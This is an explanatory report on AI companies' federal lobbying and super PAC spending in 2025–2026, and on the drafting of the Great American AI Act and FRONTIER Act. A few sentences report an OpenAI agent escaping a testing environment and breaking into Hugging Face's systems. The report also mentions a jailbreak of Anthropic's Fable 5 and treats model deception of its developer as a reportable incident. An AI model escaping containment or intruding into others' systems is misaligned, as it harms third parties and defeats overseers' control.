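Lobbying and election campaigns cost companies far more than essays or podcast appearances, and federal law makes companies and donors report much of what they spend on them. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, Infobae (2026) reported from their filings. The election money was far larger, with one super PAC network alone raising over $140 million.

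### What six companies spent

The table gives federal lobbying in millions of dollars. The sums cover every subject a company lobbied on, not only AI.

| Company | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.36 | about 0.9 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 1.29 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
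| Meta | about 8.0 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google | about 3.7 (all of Alphabet) | 3.6 | 2.9 (all of Alphabet: 4.13) | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | at least 2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.69 | at least 2 |

The first-quarter 2026 figures for Anthropic and Nvidia come from the companies' own lobbying forms (Anthropic, 2026; Nvidia, 2026). Most second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Nvidia's comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). For the third quarter of 2025, Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) covers the large firms, and Legis1, a site that follows lobbying filings, covers OpenAI. Microsoft's total for early 2026 comes from the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), and Meta's latest comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*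 (2026).

Some entries are estimates or minimums. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025, which leaves an average of about $0.9 million for each quarter after the first. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, and Google usually spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, files through several subsidiaries, so its total is higher than Google's. Nvidia's registration of its own lobbyists took effect only on March 31, 2025.

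Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending grew almost sixfold in a year and a half, and OpenAI's nearly tripled, while Meta's fell. Meta still spent slightly more in the third quarter of 2026 than Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia combined. Much of Meta's spending has little to do with frontier AI, because its lobbyists also work on children's online safety, privacy and encryption.

Anthropic's increase doesn't measure how hard the company pushed for safety rules, either. In early 2026 it was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and it reported lobbying on defense procurement and its "acceptable use policy." In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline while the company negotiated. It would have needed lobbyists for these disputes even if it had no opinion about AI risk. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial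 Times that companies across the industry were lobbying for government support as much as against regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

### Lobbyists and the firms they work for

The political reform group Issue One counted 307 lobbyists for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (Munis, 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*). Alphabet had 88 and Meta 86. Anthropic listed only seven lobbyists on its own form and Nvidia five, so the 307 probably include many who work for outside firms.

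Several of the companies' in-house lobbyists used to work for members of Congress. Justin Maturo was deputy chief of staff to Representative Derek Tran, a California Democrat, until January 2026, and Anthropic listed him as a new lobbyist that same quarter. Jared Powell, who also lobbies for Anthropic, worked for Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican and former chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which later received the FRONTIER Act. One Nvidia lobbyist was a chief counsel for Zoe Lofgren on the House Judiciary Committee. Another was legislative director to Michael McCaul, a former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees chip exports.

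Outside firms recruit the same way. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, now runs AI policy at DLA Piper, which counts OpenAI among its clients. People like Samp know which aide is short of time and what kind of memo would help, and in Hall and Deardorff's theory this knowledge makes an information subsidy valuable.

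Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that outside firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related lobbying in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. This figure includes some spending unrelated to AI, because Bloomberg's reporters searched filings for words such as "AI," "robotics," "big data" and "self-driving," and counted a filing's whole fee even if it also covered taxes or trade. It leaves out what companies spend on their own staff, which is most of the spending in the table above, and work that nobody has to report. For example, the defense company TurbineOne pays a lobbying firm for advice on AI messaging, but the firm isn't registered to lobby for it.

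Keyword searches can also group together filings on unrelated subjects. cainhillier found that "safety" in a filing can mean protecting children from harmful posts or preventing an AI system from acting against its makers' intentions. Nearly all the filings that mentioned preemption before mid-2025 were about banks and other financial institutions.

The $130 million also includes spending by organizations that aren't AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect music from unlicensed use in AI training, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and a songwriters' group spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic did.

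### One filing, line by line

Anthropic's form for the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), is more detailed than many. The company filed it on July 20.

| Line | What the form asks for | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | The registrant, the client and the period | Anthropic, of San Francisco, lobbying for itself from April to June |
| 13 | Spending, to the nearest $10,000 | $1.97 million |
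| 14 | Accounting method | Method A, the lobbying law's own definition |
| 15 | General subject areas | Seven: computers, science, defense, health, consumer safety, energy and labor |
| 16 | Specific issues in each area | Up to 25 entries, 14 of them bills |
| 17 | Chambers and agencies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce and Treasury |
| 18 | Lobbyists active in each area | Seven people in all, from two on consumer safety to all seven on computers |

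Line 16 is the most informative. The bills listed there deal with chip exports, military AI, children's online safety and job losses, among other subjects. Other entries are broad, such as "Artificial Intelligence Oversight." No entry mentions loss of human control or superintelligence. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, within the period, but Anthropic didn't list it by name. The entry "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" might cover it, but is too broad to tell.

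This form and Nvidia's both list the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, two bills on chip exports, but neither shows whether the company supported them. Anthropic has asked Congress for tighter controls, while Nvidia wants to sell to China. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that one has to look at a company's public statements to learn its position. In Illinois, for instance, OpenAI publicly supported a bill to shield frontier developers from liability for some disasters, while Anthropic backed one requiring safety plans and incident reports.

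Line 17, which lists the government bodies contacted, is also vague. Anthropic listed only Congress and the White House in the first quarter, so its later addition of Commerce and Treasury is consistent with the dispute over export controls in June. But the form doesn't show whom the lobbyists met or what they proposed.

The $1.97 million is also a single sum for all seven areas, so nobody can calculate from the form how much Anthropic spent on rules for severe AI risks. The company might have spent most of the money on chip exports and very little on health care, or the reverse.

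By the third quarter, Anthropic's list had changed to include AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, an executive order by Trump renaming AI "superintelligence," and a bill to make data center companies pay for the electricity costs they cause. OpenAI lobbied that quarter on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for rivals that share information. These subjects are closer to severe AI risk, and in July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. The form lists only subjects, so it doesn't show what kind of oversight OpenAI wanted.

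### Why the totals don't agree

Nvidia's $2.15 million and Anthropic's $2.11 million in third-quarter lobbying spending are not directly comparable because the companies use different definitions of lobbying. Nvidia uses Method C, which follows the tax code's definition, while Anthropic and OpenAI use the definition in the lobbying law. The tax code's definition also covers state lobbying and appeals to the public, but it counts contact with fewer executive branch officials, which could lower Nvidia's total because the company lobbies several agencies about exports. Nvidia's total could therefore be higher or lower than it would be under the lobbying law's definition, and only Nvidia has the records to recalculate it.

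*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, put the three companies' combined third-quarter lobbying spending at about $7.5 million, but the amounts on the companies' own forms add up to $5.79 million.

The gap probably arose because POGO added the fees that outside firms reported for the same clients. Nvidia's figures support this. Its own forms for the first three quarters of 2026 total $4.69 million, while Infobae gives $6.04 million, an average of $0.45 million more per quarter. Infobae also says that Nvidia's spending rose 53.5 percent between the second and third quarters, compared with 72 percent on Nvidia's forms. Adding about $0.43 million to each quarter on the forms reduces the rise to 53.5 percent, so both calculations give nearly the same extra amount. Infobae attributed the gap to Nvidia's accounting method,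 but this can't explain it, because the method affects the number Nvidia writes on its form and the three numbers still add up to $5.79 million.

If this explanation is right, the $7.5 million counts those fees twice, since the companies' own totals already include them. One outside firm, Tower 19, had reported $220,000 from Anthropic by late 2025, according to Legis1. The lower sum is better for this comparison, and it implies faster growth. The three companies' own forms show a 31 percent rise from the second quarter, while POGO reported 23 percent.

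### The super PACs

Lobbyists can offer members of Congress information or draft amendments. Super PACs can't coordinate with candidates, but they can spend millions of dollars to help reelect or defeat a member. Three sets of committees with AI money were active before the 2026 elections.

| Network | Known donors | Affiliates | Aim | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna; Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | American Mission for Republicans, Think Big for Democrats, and the non-profit Build American AI | Light federal rules that override state AI laws | $27.4 million in primaries and $7.4 million in the general election by October 26 |
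| Public First Action | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others | Defending Our Values for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Public First for both | Transparency rules and chip export controls; no preemption | $23.3 million in primaries by late October |
| Meta's committees | Meta | American Technology Excellence Project, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | State candidates friendly to AI | "Tens of millions" pledged by the first committee |

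Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its donors had strong ties to frontier AI, but Brockman gave as an individual. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Meta's committees focus on state races, so they affect Congress mainly through the state laws that Congress has been asked to override.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, when Leading the Future was planning to spend $125 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic later clarified that the group could not use the gift for election advertisements. That restriction has limited practical effect, because the group can use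 Anthropic's money for staff and issue campaigns and spend more of its other donations on elections.

Anthropic also created AnthroPAC in April, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported. AnthroPAC is an ordinary PAC, which can give money directly to candidates. Anthropic's employees fund it and may each contribute up to $5,000 a year.

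Public First Action raised much less than Leading the Future but spent nearly as much in the primaries. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability."

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI. The version before the governor in late 2025 would have required developers to publish safety plans and report major incidents, and would have barred them from releasing "high-risk models." *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future called the bill an example of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic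 state laws" that would help China win the AI race.

The network spent $8.16 million against Bores, nearly a third of its spending in the primaries. Public First Action and its allies spent $13.16 million supporting him, more than half of theirs. Bores lost in June 2026.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, and other legislators could conclude that sponsoring a law like the RAISE Act is politically risky. But the AI group that supported Bores spent 61 percent more on the race than Leading the Future did, so the amount spent doesn't by itself explain the result. Attacks may move voters more than praise does. Voters may also have preferred another Democrat for reasons unrelated to AI.

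### What the advertisements were about

Leading the Future opposed Bores over an AI law, but not all of its ads were about AI. In May 2026 The Washington Post examined why the network was running ads about ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. The answer in the headline was "It's called winning." Ads about immigration may persuade primary voters who have never heard of preemption.

Public First Action also campaigned on subjects with broad appeal. One of its early ads praised Marsha Blackburn, who had led the Senate vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, for her work on children's online safety. Online safety overlaps with AI because children use chatbots, but the ad was not about catastrophic risk.

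The network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, did talk about AI, announcing a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override state ones. Wired reported that it was also paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat, while avoiding technical discussion of whether AI systems are good or safe. The Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies, connected Build American AI to several fake social media accounts. One of them, "@JonathanDoomer," pretended to be an AI critic and posted memes promoting violence against AI development. Build American AI said that such accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

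Disclosure of the election spending also has gaps. The Campaign Legal Center complained to federal election regulators in May 2026 about Leading the Future's committees. It accused them of paying their contractors through shell companies, which would hide who produced their campaigns.

If a candidate wins after many ads about immigration, the win doesn't show what voters think of AI rules, but the candidate may still remember who paid for the ads.

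### What the election results can show

Apart from its spending on Bores, Leading the Future divided its primary spending almost evenly between the parties, with about $10.2 million for 21 Republicans, including $259,000 for Obernolte, and $9.1 million for 14 Democrats. Public First Action spent $1.62 million on Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI task force. It also spent about $3.5 million supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Nancy Pelosi's House seat.

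Both networks supported Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican, with $473,000 from Leading the Future and $808,000 from Public First Action. Two groups that want opposite things from Congress could therefore both count the same victory, which is one reason to distrust a super PAC's win rate.

A larger problem is that super PACs can back candidates who are already likely to win. Many of the Democrats on Leading the Future's list, such as Ritchie Torres and Jimmy Panetta, already held their seats, and sitting members usually win. A group that backs enough of them will have a high win rate even if its ads persuade nobody. To estimate the effect of the money, a researcher would need to compare backed candidates with similar ones who got no money, in races that were equally close before the spending began. Even that comparison could mislead, because the groups may choose candidates using information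 the researcher lacks, such as private polling.

In November, a candidate's party mattered more than their endorsements. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate 56 to 44. A swing that large would have helped Democrats and hurt Republicans whichever AI group had backed them.

Nevertheless, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, Lau and colleagues reported. Incoming Democratic committee leaders treated the result as a reason to investigate the industry. But the question combined two subjects, so someone angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of superintelligence. A supporter of new data centers would have given that answer too. People are also not very reliable judges of what decided their vote.

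### The cryptocurrency precedent

Leading the Future took its approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Chris Lehane helped start Fairshake before he joined OpenAI. He and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs discussed Leading the Future before it launched. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's chief spokesman.

Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections, and nearly all the candidates they supported won. They spent roughly $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Most of the ads did not mention cryptocurrency. In July 2025, Congress passed a law the cryptocurrency industry had wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency.

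That sequence made Fairshake look very powerful, but the same doubts apply. Brown was running in a state that Trump won by about 11 points, so he might have lost anyway. Shakeel Hashim raised a similar objection in 2025.

The AI network also faced harder conditions. Fairshake had no well-funded opponent, and few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency, so members of Congress could side with the industry at little political risk. Leading the Future had a rival with tens of millions of dollars, and many voters were worried about AI. By late October, Leading the Future had spent about $35 million on candidates, roughly a quarter of the money it had raised and of Fairshake's 2024 total.

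But a super PAC can influence Congress without changing an election. A member who sees $8 million spent against a state legislator may decide not to risk the same by sponsoring a similar bill, even if unsure whether the money defeated Bores. Anton Leicht expected this fear to weaken safety advocates in Congress. Bill sponsorship would be a better test than election results. If the threat worked, members who expected a close primary should have become less willing to sponsor frontier AI bills after August 2025, compared with members in safe seats. Public First Action complicates the test, because its money gave some of the same members a reason to sponsor those bills.

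## 2026: the drafting of a federal law on frontier AI

Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a bill overriding state AI laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Trahan said she joined him because Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model had extraordinary hacking abilities. The company's warning therefore helped bring about the bill. It is harder to find out who shaped the bill's wording, which changed a great deal after June.

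### Mythos and the export controls

Steidler's *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* reports that Anthropic told the Trump administration about Mythos on April 7, 2026, and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. Officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to stop states from regulating AI. Bullock, a legal researcher who calls himself "an AI safety guy," says their tone changed quickly. Some senior officials considered requiring developers to get a license before releasing a frontier model, much as drugmakers need approval for a new drug.

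On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking frontier developers to submit new models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners." Security agencies would design classified tests. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Amodei responded by proposing mandatory testing by third parties. Under his proposal, governments could then block a release that posed a high risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or self-improvement by AI systems.

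Ten days after the order, the government acted against Anthropic's models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Senior officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" didn't justify cutting off everyone. The Commerce Department then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it shut off public access worldwide.

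Four House members from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask what law allowed the controls and when people would get the models back. Trahan said the administration was deciding "company by company who gets access to the newest AI model," with no law or process. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process "grounded in technical facts." Dean Ball, who was about to join Anthropic's rival OpenAI, complained that the government's approval requirements kept changing and were always secret.

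On June 26, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on June 30 but reserved the right to "reevaluate." Meanwhile, the White House had persuaded OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Large developers that had asked Congress to hold back in 2025 now had a reason to want a statute, because an official could otherwise shut down a product without publishing any standard.

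### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, eight days before the export controls. Four colleagues, two from each party, supported its release. The announcement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), invited comments from experts and the public. The sponsors already faced objections from opposite sides. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had met significant pushback over preempting state laws, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

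Only part of the 269 pages concerned frontier AI. Another part would have required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

The frontier rules addressed "catastrophic risk," which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model could cause this harm by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. The House draft listed loss of control alongside weapons of mass destruction, whereas some senators at the 2023 hearings had turned questions about it into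 questions about jobs.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for handling these risks and follow it. Twice a year, an independent organization licensed by the government would have checked whether they had done so and whether the plan was good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing center, would have issued the licenses. Its budget would have risen from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

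Much of this text came from the states. Bullock found that the drafters had taken some of the transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53. The $500 million threshold also comes from SB 53, and Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that law's exemption for smaller companies. This is the clearest case of a company's request reaching the federal draft, but Anthropic's federal lobbying reports would not describe it because the request went through a state legislature.

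Another passage came from public health law. The draft protected licensed auditors from lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct. It defined willful misconduct by reference to a statute that shields the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The borrowed language would have required anyone suing an AI auditor to describe misconduct relating to "the covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the victim, a phrase about drugs and medical devices. The phrase was gone by July, but the protection for auditors stayed.

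Bullock liked the licensing system. Illinois also requires audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, who he thinks will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Their main reason to be strict would be fear of a lawsuit. Under the federal draft, auditors would have feared losing their licenses instead. But because the draft removed most of the legal risk, the system would have depended heavily on how strict the licensing agency was. Bullock noted that Lutnick, who would oversee the agency, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

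Federal regulators could also have set a minimum quality for safety plans, which California can't easily do. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" plan, although Musk often warns about superintelligence.

Bullock still thought Congress should reject the draft as written, mainly because of its preemption clause, which would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. No existing preemption law uses that phrase, so nobody could be sure how courts would interpret it. Trahan's office said the draft would turn the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into national standards. It listed two other California laws that the draft would override in whole or in part, one on summaries of training data and one on watermarks.

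The timing was also unfavorable to the states. Preemption would have started immediately, but developers would have had up to a year to publish their plans and hire auditors. The federal rules and the preemption would both have expired after three years, so states would have given up three years of enforcement in exchange for about two years of the main federal duties.

Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* lists two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the draft's supporters. The council's educational arm had just taken ten House aides to Austin. Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology, criticized the preemption clause. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that some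 business groups also opposed the draft, as did labor and civil society groups.

### Eleven bills and the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then split the draft into eleven narrower bills and the FRONTIER Act, which contains the rules for frontier developers. The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and it went to the Science Committee as well as Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

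| | June 4 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Reported November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers with over $50 million in annual revenue; most duties begin at $500 million | All frontier developers for basic duties; more duties for "large" and "very large" ones | No change reported |
| Outside audits | Every six months, by a licensed auditor | Yearly for large developers; for very large ones, also a licensed assessment at least every six months | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
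| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | More reporting |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, plus up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order | No change reported |
| Emergency powers | None | Commerce may suspend or restrict a model | No change reported |
| Preemption | State laws on developing AI models | State laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Only state laws weaker than the federal one |
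| Expiry | Three years | None | No change reported |

The new thresholds in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) depend on spending as well as revenue. To count as large, a developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said this would keep the rules from applying to startups. But a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would also be exempt from the planning and audit duties, however powerful its models were.

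Regulators could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training methods keep getting more efficient, as Amodei described to the Senate in 2023, developers will be able to build dangerous models with fewer than the 10^26 operations that trigger the rules. Congress would then have to amend the law to cover those models.

The July bill kept the requirement for licensed auditors only for very large developers. Large developers could hire any competent third party with no financial stake in the company. The bill's wording for this option, such as "generally accepted auditing" and "demonstrated competence to perform the audit," closely matches the Illinois law that Bullock had criticized as too vague.

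A licensed auditor would send its report to the company and the government at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain in writing what it was doing about any recommendations, and the auditor would then have seven days to assess whether that was enough. The company could be fined for not answering, but not automatically for rejecting a recommendation. However, regulators could write rules requiring it to fix certain problems.

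Both versions give auditors a difficult standard to apply. A developer's precautions are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An auditor would have to compare possible medical discoveries with a small chance of mass deaths, and the result would be as much a guess as Amodei's estimate of disaster. A company could also argue that enormous expected benefits justify an enormous risk.

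The July bill made incident reporting stricter than it was in the June draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had compared that draft with the state laws and found several differences. For example, New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report an incident, and the state laws count a model's deception of its developer as an incident. The July bill adopted both rules, along with a registration requirement like those in New York and Illinois. The drafters may have read the comparison, or they may have gone back to the state laws themselves.

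### The power to stop a model

The largest addition was an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to order a company to suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company used the model only internally.

A first order could rest on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. It could ask for a hearing within ten days. The order would last at most 45 days. To continue after that, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. Courts could review the final order, but before it was issued they could hear only constitutional challenges. Willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

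These orders would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise, a company could fine-tune a suspended model slightly and release it under another name.

The section would also protect companies. No official, including the president, could use any other legal power to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the company could sue if officials tried. Anthropic had asked for something close to this in June, when it accepted that governments should block some releases but wanted a fair process. The section would not fully prevent another episode like that one, because an administration could give a different reason for acting, such as keeping technology from China.

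It is unclear whether the bill would have allowed the June controls. Lutnick would have had to find that the jailbreak in Fable 5 created a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Amodei would have disputed that finding. However, the July bill added help with cyber weapons to the list of catastrophic risks.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, connected the bill to a newer event, an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its agent was behind an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary*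 (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), whose file name is also dated July 21, already describes the emergency power. OpenAI's announcement probably helped the sponsors promote that section, but it came too late to be the reason they wrote it.

### A narrower but permanent preemption

The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws than the June draft but would do so permanently. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws. California's law on training-data summaries would probably survive, because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

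Bullock had called for this kind of exchange, in which Congress overrides only the state laws it replaces. He thought most safety advocates would then support the bill or stay neutral. Shakeel Hashim had suggested a similar trade in 2025, and Amodei had said he could accept one.

However, the July bill removed the three-year limit, which Trahan's office had defended in June as a way to keep Congress involved. Without it, states could not strengthen their rules if AI became more dangerous and Congress did nothing. Preemption would still begin immediately, while the large developers would have a year to publish their plans.

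### Who asked for what

A sponsor's statement or matching text can document a link between a request and a bill. Without either, the only evidence is that the request came before a change to the bill.

| Provision | Public requests and objections | What became of it | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for smaller companies | Anthropic proposed an early version for California's SB 53 | California's $500 million line in June; spending tests in July | Documented through California: Amodei's account and the matching threshold |
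| Outside audits | The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants them for every frontier developer; Anthropic wanted mandatory third-party testing | In both versions | Wording documented: it matches Illinois law. Requests: timing only |
| Incident reports | Anthropic backed an Illinois bill that required them; the Leadership Now Project, a business group, called for them in November | 15 days in June, 72 hours in July, reportedly more in November | Timing only |
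| Power to stop a model | Anthropic supported one with a fair process; the Leadership Now Project also wants one | Absent in June, added in July | Timing only |
| Preemption | OpenAI and Google asked for it in 2025; two trade associations supported the June draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO criticized the clause | Narrower in July, but permanent | Partly documented: a sponsor credited outside critics in general |
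| Whistleblower protection | Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for it in 2024; Bullock wanted it to cover dangers that break no law | In the June draft; not in the FRONTIER Act | Documented interest from Trahan's office, but no matching text |

Scott Peters, a sponsor of the July bill and one of the California Democrats who had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, said "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" had improved it. He didn't name anyone or say which clauses their input had changed. He also didn't mention companies, although some probably commented too.

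The whistleblower section shows why a private assurance is weak evidence. The June draft protected employees who reported violations of federal law. Bullock considered this protection nearly useless, because state laws already covered such employees and a company could create a serious danger without breaking any law. He reported that Trahan's office had signaled it might fix the problem, but the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. The sponsors may have left it out to keep the bill within one committee's jurisdiction, or because someone objected.

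The audits are hard to trace for a different reason. At the conference Saxena covered, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside auditing. If both groups wanted audits, their presence in a bill can't show which group had more influence. Preemption is more informative because the groups disagreed about it. The resulting clause was permanent, as the companies wanted, but covered much less, as their critics wanted.

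The July text also contains traces of an earlier version. The bill's definitions are numbered, but many of its cross-references use letters for them, so someone must have changed the format without updating those references. If the sponsors released their earlier drafts with the comments they received, readers could see when each clause appeared and who suggested it.

### Trahan's November revision

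In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought Congress might combine it with the other bills for a House vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so California or New York could still set stricter rules. This would address much of the criticism from labor and consumer groups. But the companies would lose most of what they wanted from preemption, since they would still have to follow different rules in different states.

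Trahan would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei had listed self-improvement among the dangers in his June testing proposal. Others had also raised the idea, and there is no evidence that Trahan took it from him.

With their new majority, Democrats could pass the revision in the House without Obernolte. The Senate would be harder because they will be four votes short of overcoming a filibuster. Trump could also veto the bill. A bill without Republican sponsors would be less likely to pass the Senate or avoid a veto.

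### The rival proposals

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department and bar companies from releasing the most advanced models without taking part. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. That requirement is closer to the licensing Altman requested in 2023 than anything in the FRONTIER Act, which lets companies release a model without the government's permission except in an emergency.

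Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on July 21, 2026. The bill would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release. Companies would report safety incidents voluntarily, so they might not tell the government about the most embarrassing ones.

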